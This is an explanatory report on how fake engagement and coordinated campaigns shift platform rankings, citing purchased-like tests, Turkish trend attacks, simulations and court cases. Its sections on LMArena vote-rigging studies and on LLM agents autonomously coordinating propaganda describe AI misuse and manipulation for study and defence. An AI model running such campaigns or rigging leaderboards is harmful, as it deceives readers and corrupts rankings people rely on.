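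Download counts have also misled people outside Music Lab. Glenski and Weninger describe an experiment in which Hanson and Putler raised the download counters of randomly chosen software. Users were significantly more likely to download the programs whose counters had risen most.

### What happens to purchased engagement

In these experiments, the site displayed or counted the votes the researchers added, but a platform may delete likes that someone has bought. Since 2019, the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence has bought engagement in a series of tests to see how much of it platforms remove.

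In the latest test, from September to November 2025, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues registered 28 fake accounts and published 126 nonpolitical posts. The posts received 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares on seven platforms, and the researchers traced this engagement to 30,011 accounts. The report lists a cost of €252 but gives the same figure for a separate test of advertisements, so the cost per like is uncertain.

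In the smaller 2024 test, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues spent €58 with six sellers and received 11,725 likes, 8,233 views, 3,150 shares and 1,150 comments on 44 posts. The table compares the results.

| Platform | Accounts removed, 2024 | Accounts removed, 2025 | Engagement left after four weeks, 2024 | Engagement left after four weeks, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 82% | 62% | 43% |
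| YouTube | 2% | 55% | 79% | 56% |
| VKontakte | 2% | 96% | 99% | 70% |
| Facebook | 25% | 39% | 93% | 79% |
| Instagram | 10% | 22% | 99% | 84% |
| TikTok | 3% | 4% | 100% | 68% or 83% |
| Bluesky | not tested | 55% | not tested | 100% |

The 2025 report gives two figures for TikTok's remaining engagement. Either would be an improvement on 2024, when almost all of it stayed.

Removing an account does not necessarily remove its likes. VKontakte, a Russian social network, took down 96% of the accounts that had delivered engagement in 2025, yet 70% of the engagement remained. Bluesky removed more than half of the accounts but none of the engagement. A regulator who counts only the fake accounts a platform has closed could be badly misled about what its users still see.

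Purchased engagement arrived more slowly in 2025. On average, about 76.5% of an order came within 72 hours, compared with about 96% a year earlier. The researchers interpret slow delivery as a sign that platforms are blocking more purchased engagement. Sellers might also have chosen to spread out their deliveries, and the test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The price of engagement is a poor guide to its effect. The researchers priced a standard basket of 100 likes, 100 comments, 1,000 views and 100 followers or friends on each platform. In 2025 the basket cost the most on X and the least on Bluesky, but €10 would still buy 156,000 views on X. Comments have generally cost several times as much as likes or views because they take more work.

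Purchased likes that stay on a post do not prove that more people saw it, because a platform can display a like without counting it in ranking. The NATO centre's tests measured whether purchased engagement arrived and how long it lasted. They did not measure how many more real people saw the posts, or compare the posts' reach with that of similar posts without purchased engagement.

The advertising test came closer to measuring exposure, but the platforms' own advertising systems supplied that exposure. The researchers used purchased fake accounts to run €130 of ad campaigns, which received 206,234 views and 200 likes. They then spent €121 on fake comments for the same ads. Instagram ended up with 340% of the comments ordered, X with about 25%, YouTube with 21%, Facebook with less than 1% and TikTok with none. The test showed that fake accounts could buy advertising, but not that the comments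 caused anyone to see it.

The uneven deliveries would also complicate an experiment on reach. A researcher who orders 100 comments for each of 50 posts might get 340 on some and none on others. Even if the orders were assigned at random, the number of comments delivered would depend on the platform and the seller. It would be safer to compare all posts assigned a purchase, including those where the order never arrived, with all posts left alone.

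### Faking a trend with tweets that disappear

Purchased engagement can also disappear after it has had an effect. *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2019) documented this on Twitter's list of trending topics. Astroturfing means making an organised campaign look like spontaneous public support. In these attacks, accounts under common control posted tweets containing a chosen keyword at nearly the same time, then deleted them within minutes.

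Twitter updated its trends every five minutes based on recent tweets but did not check whether those tweets still existed, so a keyword could reach the list after the tweets that put it there were gone. The attackers used both fake accounts and the accounts of real people whose login details they had obtained. The researchers confirmed this by signing up their own account to a "free followers" scheme, which used it to post and delete 563 tweets over six months.

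The tweets were mostly random strings of Turkish words, such as one that translates as "to organize milk frost deposit panel". This made the attacks easy to recognise in an archive holding 1% of all tweets. Elmas and colleagues found 32,895 attacked trends in Turkey between June 2015 and September 2019, counting a keyword again if it trended on another day. About 108,000 accounts took part. *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (2023) reports that the attackers used the same sets of accounts for many attacks.

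To check whether the attacks created trends or joined ones that were already rising, the researchers recorded the top 50 trends every five minutes in the summer of 2019 and looked at the tweets that preceded each one. For 1,166 of 1,650 attacked trends, every earlier tweet in their sample had been deleted by the time the keyword reached the list. They conclude that the attacks created at least 90.6% of the trends from scratch and merely promoted 3.7%.

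Attacked keywords also behaved differently from other trends:

- Most entered the list in the top five, while other trends entered at all positions about equally often.
- They typically reached the list about five minutes after the tweets, compared with a median of 63 minutes for other trends.
- Those that entered in the top ten stayed on the list for a median of 105 minutes, compared with 60 for other trends that entered in the top ten.

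On an average day, attacked trends made up 47.5% of the keywords that reached Turkey's top five and 19.7% of those that reached the top ten worldwide. Their share of Turkey's top five peaked at 68.4%, four days before the rerun of Istanbul's mayoral election in June 2019.

The evidence that these attacks changed ranking is strong, although nobody assigned them at random. The tweets came just before the trend, and in most cases almost no other activity could explain it. The estimated success rate of 94.8% is less certain. A small attack that failed might not appear in a 1% sample, and the researchers warn that their figure may be skewed towards attacks with many accounts.

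The study did not measure how many people saw the trends. The public's response to them varied widely. Only the attackers' accounts tweeted a hashtag advertising a café in Samsun, while popular users took up a slogan supporting Ekrem İmamoğlu, a candidate in the Istanbul election. A hashtag meaning "Syrians get out!" caused widespread controversy and drew attention partly because it was hostile. Appearing on the trends list gave each keyword a chance to be noticed, but how people responded depended partly on the keyword itself.

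These attacks are therefore only partly a case of influence without a message. The tweets had no meaningful content and disappeared, so a moderator would have found little left to remove. But the operators chose the keyword, and a slogan such as "Syrians get out!" is itself a message. The few attacks in which accounts pushed up a keyword that other people had already made popular are clearer cases of pure amplification.

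The case also shows how survival rates can mislead in the other direction. If a platform deletes fake likes after two weeks, its removal rate will look good even if the likes brought the post a large audience on the first day. An investigator needs to know when the ranking system used the signals as well as when the platform removed them. Elmas and colleagues told Twitter about the flaw in July 2019 and again in June 2020, and the attacks were still going on in February 2021.

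### Why recent tests of reach are scarce

A direct test on a current platform would randomly assign fake engagement to some posts and measure organic reach, the number of real people who see a post without paid promotion. There appear to be no public randomised tests of this kind from 2025 or 2026 for TikTok, Instagram, YouTube or X. The NATO centre's recent tests cover all four platforms, but they measure whether fake engagement is delivered and later removed. It is still unknown how much an extra thousand likes now adds to a post's reach on any of the four.

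Ethics is one obstacle, because researchers who boost a post mislead the people who see it and may push other people's posts down, all without consent. The Reddit team in the Vice article apologised for doing so. Glenski and Weninger limited the interference to one vote per item. The NATO centre boosted only its own posts and kept politics out of them, but its payments still went to the sellers it was investigating. According to the 2025 report, one of them is suspected of having been based in Russia, which also raises questions about sanctions.

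Buying engagement also breaks the platforms' rules. A platform that notices the test can close the accounts or delete the engagement partway through, and it may do so more often for boosted posts than for others. Comparing only the remaining posts would bias the result. In 2025 Bluesky removed all of the NATO centre's own posting accounts about two months into the test, and X removed two of four.

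Access to data is another problem. Reddit gave researchers a public score in 2013, and Twitter published its list of trends. Feeds now differ for each viewer, so a post has no single position for an outsider to record. People can usually see how many views their own posts get, but may be unable to tell real viewers from automated accounts. New accounts don't solve this, because they have few real followers and their posts may reach almost nobody, with or without added likes.

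Platforms could run a better test without creating fake engagement. They could take posts that have already received suspicious likes, ignore those likes when ranking a random half of the posts, and compare how many real people see each half. Any difference would show how much exposure the suspicious likes were adding through ranking. Both groups would still display the suspicious likes, so the test would not measure how the inflated counts affect readers. To measure that, a platform could hide the suspicious likes from randomly chosen viewers without changing the ranking.

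## Estimating a campaign's effect from records and simulations

Investigators usually discover a campaign while it is running or after it has ended. By then, people have already seen feeds it may have changed, and investigators can't observe the feeds those people would have seen without it. Randomised vote experiments avoid this problem by leaving some posts alone as a control group, but a campaign's operator doesn't set one aside.

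It is tempting to fill the gap by counting what the campaign's accounts did. Suppose a hashtag received 10,000 re-shares, and automated accounts made 3,000 of them. Their share of activity is 30%. Their effect on real people is a different quantity:

effect = re-shares by real people with the campaign − re-shares by real people without it

The records show that real people re-shared the hashtag 7,000 times, but not how often they would have done so without the campaign. If they would have re-shared it 4,000 times anyway, the campaign's effect is 3,000 re-shares, and if they would have re-shared it all 7,000 times, the effect is zero. A much smaller campaign could have a larger effect. Its 100 early re-shares, or 1% of the total, might put the hashtag on a trends list where most of the real users then find it.

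Researchers have two substitutes for the missing feed. They can use records to reconstruct who passed a post to whom and work out how well placed the campaign's accounts were. To treat the result as an effect, they must assume that the records show the real paths and that people would not have come across the post some other way. They can also build a model of the platform and run it with and without the campaign. This allows a direct comparison, but only within the model, so its value depends on how closely the model's ranking and users resemble the real ones.

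### Reconstructing spread from retweets

*Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) starts with 11.3 million tweets about the United Kingdom's general election of December 2019, posted by 1.2 million users over one month. Earlier research had labelled some of these users as coordinated because they behaved unusually alike.

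A cascade is a post and the chain of retweets that spread it. Twitter's data credited every retweet to the original author, even if the user had found the post through someone else's retweet. The cascades in the study therefore depend on the assumption that each user retweeted from the most recent retweeter they followed. Users who followed no earlier retweeter form separate pieces.

Di Marco and colleagues counted the ordinary users who took a post directly from a coordinated account. They then calculated the highest count that the same number of accounts could have achieved from any positions in that cascade, and divided one by the other:

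ρ = observed influence / highest possible influence

If three coordinated accounts passed a post to 6 ordinary users, and three accounts in the best positions would have reached 60, ρ would be 0.1. ρ was roughly that low in the larger cascades among the 4,116 analysed. Higher values appeared mainly in small cascades with few coordinated accounts.

### The independent cascade model

For several other campaigns, Di Marco and colleagues had no separate cascades, only networks showing who had retweeted whom. These came from a collection of state-backed operations whose accounts Twitter had taken down, together with ordinary users who had posted about the same topics. To estimate how far the campaign accounts could spread a post, the researchers used the independent cascade model, which works in rounds:

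1. A chosen set of accounts, called seeds, starts out active.
2. Each newly active account gets one chance to activate each account that has retweeted it, and succeeds with probability p.
3. The accounts it activates do the same in the next round, until a round activates nobody.

Suppose B and C have both retweeted A, D has retweeted both B and C, and p is 0.3. If A is the seed, B and C each have a 30% chance of becoming active. The post has a 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 chance of reaching D through B, and the same chance through C. The chance that it reaches D by at least one route is 1 − 0.91², or about 0.17. The expected number of active accounts, including A, is therefore 1 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.17 = 1.77. If B is the seed, D is the only other account that can become active, and the expected number is 1.3. An operator would have more potential influence with an account in A's position than in B's, whatever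 the account posted.

Calculating the effect exactly is impractical for networks of thousands of accounts, so the researchers ran the model 20 times for each set of seeds, with p set to 0.3. They compared the campaign's accounts with the same number of accounts from the network's densely connected core, and with accounts picked at random. The comparison matters because the count of active accounts includes the seeds, so a campaign with many accounts would score well even if nobody else responded.

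In most of the Iranian campaigns, and in those linked to Ecuador and Cuba, the campaign's accounts activated more of the network than the core accounts did. Campaigns linked to Russia, China and Thailand generally had less relative influence. The number of accounts did not explain the differences (its correlation with relative influence was 0.14). Results were similar for other values of p.

To find out why the UK result was so different, Di Marco and colleagues extracted a cascade from each retweet network and calculated its ρ. Most values were high, so the choice of method does not explain the gap. They suggest that the UK campaign may have been ineffective, or that the detection method may have labelled the wrong accounts. The UK accounts were labelled only because they acted alike, whereas Twitter had tied the other accounts to state operations. The gap could also come partly from how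 the second collection was put together. It contains only campaign accounts and a selected comparison group, so the campaign accounts may look more central than they were on Twitter as a whole.

Neither calculation gives a causal effect. Someone who retweeted a post from a coordinated account might have seen it from a friend an hour later anyway. Di Marco and colleagues describe their simulation results as estimates of "structural diffusion potential", because the model leaves out ranking, timing, and differences between posts and between people. The method also uses only retweets, so an operation that only liked posts would not appear in these records, even if its likes had changed what people saw.

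### A ranking that votes alone can move

Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, is a website that ranks AI models by public vote. A user enters a prompt, sees replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site then estimates a score for each model with the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Here a and b are the scores of models A and B. If the scores are equal, each model has a 50% chance of winning. If A's score is higher by 1, A's chance is about 73%. The site chooses the scores that best fit all the votes, so a vote between B and C can also change A's score. For example, if B's score rises, A's past wins over B count for more.

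Votes determine the site's ranking, so they can influence people without a message, and their effect is unusually easy to isolate. The site has released many past votes, so researchers can add votes to a copy, recalculate the ranking and compare it with the original. That comparison is missing for a social media feed. Two studies from 2025 used this method with about 1.7 million real votes, without affecting the live site.

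In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), Huang, Nasr and colleagues simulated an attacker that votes only when the model it wants to promote seems to be one of the two being compared. They assumed that the attacker recognises that model 95% of the time.

| Change in rank | Votes cast | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
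| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker has to submit about 60 prompts for every vote because the site picks models almost at random from more than a hundred. Low-ranked models usually have fewer votes, so each new vote counts for more.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) simulates an attacker who votes on every pair, including pairs without the promoted model. With 20,000 votes, this attacker raised a model by about 10 places on average, while one who voted only on pairs containing the model raised it by about 4. One model rose 15 places with about 27,000 votes. Min and colleagues count every pair the attacker sees as a vote, so their totals correspond to the prompts in the table. Comparing their 27,000 with the 3,127 votes above would wrongly make their method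 seem less efficient.

The 20,000-vote result also assumes the attacker knows which models it is looking at. In a harder test with 25 models, where the attacker had to infer their identities, two versions of the method gained about 5 and 3 places on average.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used a smaller set of about 100,000 votes on 55 models. Adding up to 10,000 votes raised some models by as many as 20 places, while a gain of two or three places took less than 2% of the total. Models just below a cluster of close rivals were the easiest to move, because a small rise in score carried them past several others. The number of places gained is therefore a poor measure of how much a campaign changed the underlying scores.

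The number of votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. LMArena's main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, so at that rate, moving up two or three places could take up to 100,000 votes.

A campaign can also work with honest votes. Fleisig and colleagues raised some models by up to 15 places by adding contests in a language that suited the promoted model. They kept the real outcomes, so an investigator who examined those votes one at a time would find nothing wrong.

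### Defences for the leaderboard

Huang and colleagues analysed several defences by asking how much each would add to the attacker's costs:

total cost = (N / m) × cost per account + N × cost per action + set-up cost

N is the number of actions needed and m is the number the site allows per account, so the attacker needs N / m accounts, rounded up. With no defences, one account is enough and actions cost almost nothing, so the set-up cost of about $440 is nearly the whole cost. If the site allowed 100 prompts per account, the attacker in the table who needed 206,000 prompts would need 2,060 accounts. Requiring a login raises the cost of each account, and a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop bots, raises the cost of each action.

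The researchers also tested a statistical check that compares a user's votes with those of ordinary users. It detected crude attackers but could miss those who imitated normal voting. Publishing slightly altered scores made the imitators easier to detect but made the leaderboard less accurate.

Min and colleagues tested a similar check, which had similar weaknesses, and two other defences. Suspending users who cast the same kind of vote many times in a row removed 80% of the gain from one simple strategy. Discarding votes that strongly contradicted past results was less effective. At the strictest setting, the best attacks still gained six or seven places. Such a filter also discards some honest votes, because weaker models sometimes give the better reply.

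These simulations left out the bot protection and usage limits that Chatbot Arena already had. Its operators told Huang and colleagues that they knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. The studies show how far added votes can move the ranking, but not how many people choose a different model as a result.

### Separating the interactions from the content

A feed is harder to recalculate than a leaderboard because what people see affects what they do, which affects what the system shows next. In *CoSimRec*, Li, Shao and Lyu (2026) simulated this loop with 200 agents and 1,000 items, including 40 that a campaign promoted. They drew on public records of news reading, film ratings and music listening. In each of 30 steps, the campaign's accounts interacted with the promoted items, the recommender gave every other simulated user a list of ten items, and those users responded.

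The study covers six recommenders:

- one that picks items at random;
- one that ranks them by popularity;
- a "feedback" ranker that combines popularity with the user's interests, freshness and other signals;
- two matrix factorisation models (MF and BPR-MF), which infer tastes from past interactions;
- LightGCN, which learns from the network of links between users and items.

Li and colleagues measured exposure as the share of recommendation slots filled by promoted items, excluding slots shown to the campaign's own accounts. Suppose other users receive 1,000 slots. If promoted items fill 40 of them without the campaign and 180 with it, the campaign raises exposure from 4% to 18%, a lift of 14 percentage points.

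The comparison run kept the 40 promoted items and removed only the campaign's interactions, so the researchers' lift measures what those interactions added. A random recommender would give the items about 4% of the slots without any campaign. If the researchers had removed the items as well, they would have counted that 4% as an effect of the coordinated accounts.

The table shows the average lift, in percentage points, for the larger of two simulated campaigns.

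| Data | Random | Popularity | Feedback ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.0 | 2.6 | 8.4 |
| Films | 0.0 | 14.1 | 15.6 |
| Music | 0.0 | 47.0 | 39.4 |

The same campaign took almost half the available slots in one setting and made no difference in another. Its effect also varied among the more elaborate recommenders. On the music data, the lift was 25.9 points for MF but only 1.5 for BPR-MF.

Li and colleagues measure the size of these campaigns in actions, not as a share of accounts. The larger campaign consisted of 1,120 interactions with promoted items, concentrated in short periods, and the smaller one consisted of 552, spread over time. Because the two differ in both volume and timing, the larger campaign's stronger results do not show that acting in sync helped. The effect also depends on audience size. When the researchers added ordinary users but kept the campaign the same size,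 its lift on the music data fell.

The LightGCN tests used shares of fake profiles from 5% to 30%. In a preliminary test on film ratings, 5% fake profiles raised a little-watched film by about 1,250 places on average, but not into the top 20. The film's success rate at reaching users' top-20 lists was 5.5% with 10% fake profiles and 97% with 20%.

In the full simulation, which followed nine other films through repeated retraining, exposure barely changed until fake profiles reached 20%. At 25%, exposure rose by about 3.5 points. Profiles that interacted only with the promoted film had almost no effect at any level. Li and colleagues warn against treating 25% as a general threshold, since it comes from one dataset and one type of fake profile.

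The exposure figures depend less on guesses about human behaviour than the engagement figures do, because the researchers read exposure directly from the lists. But simulated responses still affect the later lists. When Li and colleagues replaced their response model for news with one fitted to real clicks, the lift for the feedback ranker rose from 8.5 to 10.2 points. This supports the direction of the result, though the fitted model predicted clicks only moderately well.

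### Rankings and followers in two earlier models

*Estimating the Impact of Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on Content Recommendations* (Mehta, State and colleagues, 2022) simulated Reddit with 2,500 users modelled on real ones. It compared runs with and without a campaign under five of the site's sorting options (Controversial, Rising, Top, New and Best). Under Controversial, which favours posts with many upvotes and many downvotes, misleading posts received far more views. Under Rising, which favours recent posts with many comments and upvotes, those views almost disappeared.

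This supports *CoSimRec*'s finding that the ranking rule largely determines what a campaign can achieve, but it is weaker evidence. Mehta and colleagues call the results preliminary and show them only as graphs. They also describe the simulated campaign as brigading, which they define as mass downvoting, but the outcome they report is the spread of promoted posts, so it is unclear which actions produced the increase.

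Users in the Reddit model cannot join or leave communities, and *CoSimRec* builds its lists from interactions with items, not from follows, so neither model can simulate what happens when a persona slowly gains real followers.

*Quantifying the Vulnerabilities of the Online Public Square to Adversarial Manipulation Tactics* (Truong et al., 2024) uses a model to vary how far bots have infiltrated the human follower network and how deceptive their content is. Increasing either one lowered the average quality of the posts in circulation. Infiltration accounted for most of the loss in the diversity of content and in how well the system separated good posts from bad, and both of these dropped sharply once infiltration passed about 1%.

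That 1% refers to connections between bots and people, not to the share of accounts that are bots. The bots in this model also spread low-quality posts of their own, so the result combines the effect of gaining followers with the effect of the content. *CoSimRec* was designed to separate these two effects.

### AI agents as operators and as audience

The simulated accounts described so far mostly follow fixed rules. Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2026) instead used AI agents, all running on the language model Llama 3.3 70B, in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*. The team, mainly from the University of Southern California (USC) and the University of Naples, built a small imitation of X with 50 agents. Ten were campaign operators and 40 were ordinary users, according to USC's announcement, Ballon (2026), *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns*.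 Half of the ordinary users shared the campaign's political outlook and half opposed it.

The operators had to promote a candidate and a hashtag. The researchers ran the simulation ten times, for 50 rounds each, at three levels of coordination:

- **Common goal.** Each operator knew the aim but not who else was working towards it.
- **Known teammates.** Each operator also received the names of the others.
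- **Collective decisions.** Every five rounds, the operators also reviewed their results and proposed strategies. A separate agent then selected the five most popular proposals.

| Average result | Common goal | Known teammates | Collective decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of operators' re-shares that went to other operators | 83% | 96% | 95% |
| Re-shares by ordinary agents per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
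| Comments by ordinary agents per operator post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Posts in a cascade started by an operator | 3.74 | 4.22 | 4.37 |

Orlando and colleagues stress that revealing the teammates' names worked almost as well as holding strategy meetings. But according to the paper's appendix, operators who received the names were also told to coordinate actively and that this was "not optional", which weakens the claim. Only the common-goal operators were not given this order. Even so, 83% of their re-shares were of one another's posts, perhaps because they were all looking for posts with the same hashtag.

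The other operators chose their tactics without specific instructions. Some repeated messages that had already done well. One re-shared a post because several teammates had engaged with it and another re-share might bring it to more people. In their meetings, the operators proposed boosting successful posts and keeping their wording consistent. Real campaigns have used similar tactics.

The cascade sizes include the operators' own re-shares and comments, so part of the growth from 3.74 to 4.37 may be extra activity by the campaign itself. Re-shares by ordinary agents are a better measure of response, and they rose by 59% between the lowest and highest levels of coordination.

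**But that audience was simulated too.** The ordinary users were agents running on the same language model as the operators, and they may respond to that model's writing differently than people would. The campaign controlled a fifth of the accounts, a far larger share than in a typical real operation, and no platform removed its accounts. A larger run, with 500 agents and the same proportion of campaign accounts, produced smaller cascades. Their size rose from 2.22 posts when the operators shared only a goal to 2.71 when they made decisions collectively.

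The experiment also provides little evidence about ranking. Each agent's feed drew half its posts from accounts the agent followed and half at random from others, and the paper describes no step that moves a post up because it has more likes or re-shares. Orlando and colleagues compared the three levels of coordination with one another, not with a run without operators. Their results are evidence that AI agents can organise mutual support, but not an estimate of how much a real campaign would change what people see.

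### Checking a claim that bots "drove" a topic

A report that bots made 30% of the posts about a topic can be accurate even if the topic would have been just as popular without them. Before accepting that they drove it, a reader should:

- find out what the percentage counts, since a share of accounts, posts or re-shares is not a share of what real people saw;
- subtract the campaign's own actions from any growth in engagement;
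- look for an estimate of what would have happened without the campaign, and check whether it removes only the added engagement or the promoted content as well;
- compare the timing, because accounts that arrived after real users had taken up the topic cannot have started it, though they may have prolonged it;
- check how the researchers identified the accounts, since mistaking enthusiastic supporters for bots inflates the bots' share;
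- if the evidence comes from a simulation, ask whether its ranking rule, audience and proportion of fake accounts resemble those of the platform in question.

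## Judging harm when no post breaks a rule

When a campaign only boosts other people's lawful posts, any harm comes from how the boost affects readers, other authors and anyone whose income depends on like, follower or share counts.

Suppose a town is planning a bridge, and 100 residents comment on a news story about it. Fifty support the bridge and fifty oppose it. The site shows only the ten comments with the most likes, and an operator uses fake accounts to like comments against the bridge until they fill nine of those places. Residents wrote all ten comments and meant them. But someone reading the page will probably think most of the town opposes the bridge, and some comments supporting it have lost places that real readers' likes would have given them.

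### Who is harmed and what would show it

| What the campaign does | Who is harmed | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses which genuine voices rise | Readers, who get a skewed picture of opinion | The mix of views in the top places, with and without the added signals |
| Displaces other items from limited space | Authors or sellers whose items drop, and people who would have wanted to see them | Which items would have held those places, and how many real views they lost |
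| Fakes popularity | Readers who use the count as a guide | The fake share of the visible count, and how readers act when they see the true count |
| Corrupts the data that a ranking model learns from | Users who get worse recommendations, even if they never saw the boosted post | Predictions from a model trained with the suspect actions and from one trained without them |
| Diverts money | People paid from the same funds, and advertisers | Payments recalculated without the fake actions |
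| Suppresses a rival with negative signals | The rival and the rival's audience | Logs of the downvotes or reports, and the rival's exposure with and without them |

A campaign can do several of these things at once, and the evidence for one may be much stronger than for another. Displacement is easy to establish when a list has a fixed length, because an item that enters the top ten pushes another out. How much this matters depends on what dropped out, and readers lose little if the boosted post replaces a nearly identical one.

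Faked popularity can do harm even if no item moves in the ranking, since people tend to follow false votes and download counts. Corrupted training data is the hardest of the six to prove from outside, because only the platform can retrain its model without the suspect actions. The damage could also outlast the campaign, because a platform that deletes the fake accounts but keeps the model may go on making recommendations based partly on what those accounts did.

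Attackers can suppress a rival with actions that would normally help it. Kim Hyung-min reports in *A Man in His 60s Fined 3 Million Won* that in July 2017 the head of a South Korean document-appraisal company clicked on a competitor's site about 380 times through the search portal Naver. Each click cost the competitor an advertising fee, and its site disappeared from Naver's ad section. These losses were unusually direct evidence of harm, and South Korea's Supreme Court upheld a fine of 3 million won.

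### Voting on other people's comments in South Korea

"Druking" was the online name of Kim Dong-won, a South Korean blogger whose group used software to vote on readers' comments under news stories. Prosecutors also charged Kim Kyung-soo, the governor of South Gyeongsang Province, with conspiring in the scheme. Baek's *A Fateful Week of 'Comment Manipulation'* reports that the governor's case involved more than 88.4 million clicks on 1,188,000 comments under about 76,000 stories on Naver and two other portals. The clicks included likes and dislikes and took place between December 2016 and April 2018, a period that included a presidential election, according to Asia Economy's *'Druking Comment Manipulation' Kim Kyung-soo... Supreme Court Verdict on the 21st*.

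That averages about 74 clicks per comment and 16 comments per story. The votes were probably spread less evenly, but a few dozen could be enough to change which comments readers saw first under a story with few other votes.

Reports of the affair give different totals. Druking's own case covered about 1.4 million comments over a slightly shorter period, according to Asia Economy's *Supreme Court's Final Verdict on 'Whitelist' Kim Ki-chun*. Both totals measure the group's activity rather than its effect on what readers saw. To estimate that effect, Naver would have had to remove the group's votes from its logs and recalculate the order of the comments.

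The courts did not need that estimate. In July 2021 the Supreme Court confirmed the governor's two-year prison sentence and upheld only one charge, computer-related obstruction of business, as Kim Daehyun reports in *'Druking Comment Manipulation' Kim Kyung-soo Sentenced to 2 Years in Prison*. Under South Korean law, this includes disrupting someone's business by entering false information or improper commands into a computer. Here the offence was disrupting the portals' business by interfering with their ranking of comments. Prosecutors did not have to show that any comment was false or that any voter had changed their mind.

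The appeal court had acquitted the governor of breaking election law. That charge concerned an alleged offer to make someone from Druking's group consul general in Osaka, as Cho explains in *Partial Guilty Verdict on Comment Manipulation Charges*, so the acquittal does not show whether the votes on comments influenced the election. Druking received three years in prison for offences including comment manipulation and bribery, according to Kim Hyung-min in *'Comment Manipulation' by Druking Kim Dong-won Sentenced to 3 Years*.

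### Fake support for the president of Honduras

In Honduras, fake likes boosted the Facebook posts of President Juan Orlando Hernández. Of the 59,100 users who liked his posts over six weeks in June and July 2018, more than 78% were not real people. Time magazine attributes these figures to Sophie Zhang, a former Facebook data scientist who became a whistleblower after the company dismissed her in 2020. Facebook cited poor performance, while Zhang says she was dismissed for focusing on inauthentic activity.

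Zhang found that Hernández's staff were directly involved. They ran fake profiles and fake Pages, Facebook's public profiles for organisations and public figures, to pose as businesses, organisations, public figures and ordinary Hondurans. In 2019 Facebook removed accounts and Pages that had amplified positive content about the president. According to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), Facebook linked some of the activity to people who managed social media for the government.

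If 78% of the users were fake, about 46,000 accounts were fake, and the president appeared to have roughly four and a half times as many supporters as he really had among these users. The ratio could be higher or lower for any one post, because the figures count users across six weeks of posts. They are strong evidence of faked popularity, especially since Zhang could see Facebook's internal data, but they do not show how many more Hondurans saw the posts or whether the president's critics lost exposure.

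### Taking royalties from other musicians

Fake engagement can do harm even if no real person sees or hears anything different. Music streaming services commonly pay a percentage of their revenue into a royalty pool and divide it according to plays:

payment = pool × (artist's plays / all plays)

Suppose a pool of $1 million is split evenly across 200 million real plays. An artist with 2 million plays receives $10,000. If someone adds 10 million automated plays of their own songs, the total rises to 210 million and the artist's payment falls to about $9,524. The fraudster receives about $47,600. Every real artist loses about 4.8%, and their combined losses equal the fraudster's gain.

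Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, took royalties in this way from 2017 to 2024. The indictment, the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Michael Smith*, quotes an October 2017 email in which Smith counted 1,040 automated accounts, each able to play about 636 songs a day, for a total of 661,440 daily plays. At half a cent per play, he expected about $1.2 million a year. At times the scheme had as many as 10,000 active accounts, according to the indictment. In one month of 2023 the accounts produced 80.9 million plays, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026).

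From 2018 the head of an AI music company provided Smith with hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs, and simple scripts played them without using AI. Smith spread the plays over so many songs that none had to become popular, which meant the scheme could make money without changing what anyone else heard.

In March 2026, Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. On 6 October a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). Smith also agreed to return $8 million, as Cooke (2026) reports in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*. Prosecutors had wanted closer to four years.

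Smith's lawyers argued that the scheme had hardly affected any artist or songwriter, which prosecutors disputed. Both sides could find support in the royalty formula, because each artist may have lost too little to notice even though the total came to millions of dollars. The net loss was probably somewhat less than Smith received, since part of the subscription fees he paid for his automated accounts would have gone back into the royalty pools.

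### When trading likes can help readers

*Influencer Cartels* (Hinnosaar and Hinnosaar, 2024) studied nine like-trading groups for Instagram influencers, who earn money by promoting products to their followers. The paper calls these groups cartels because the members inflate their engagement to charge advertisers more. Before submitting a post, a member had to like and comment on at least the last five posts from other members, and software enforced the rule.

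In their economic model, topics lie around a circle, and Δ is the angle between two influencers' topics. When an influencer engages with someone else's post, the influencer's followers see it. For angles up to 90°, each follower gains:

benefit = cos(Δ) − sin(Δ)

The first term is how interesting the post is to the follower, and the second is the burden on their attention. The benefit is 1 when the topics are identical and falls to zero when the angle between them reaches 45°. Beyond that, followers would be better off not seeing the post.

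Without a cartel, influencers engage with one another too little. An influencer who shows followers someone else's post bears all the harm from taking up their attention, perhaps by losing followers, but receives only a fraction γ of the benefit, and the rest goes to the post's author. The influencer therefore engages only if γ × cos(Δ) is at least sin(Δ), where Δ is the angle between the post's topic and the influencer's own. If γ is 0.5, the influencer stops at about 27°, although followers would enjoy posts up to 45° away. A cartel limited to related topics can close this gap. In a cartel that accepts every topic, angles run up to 180° and the average value of cos(Δ) is zero, so followers give up attention and on average get no benefit.

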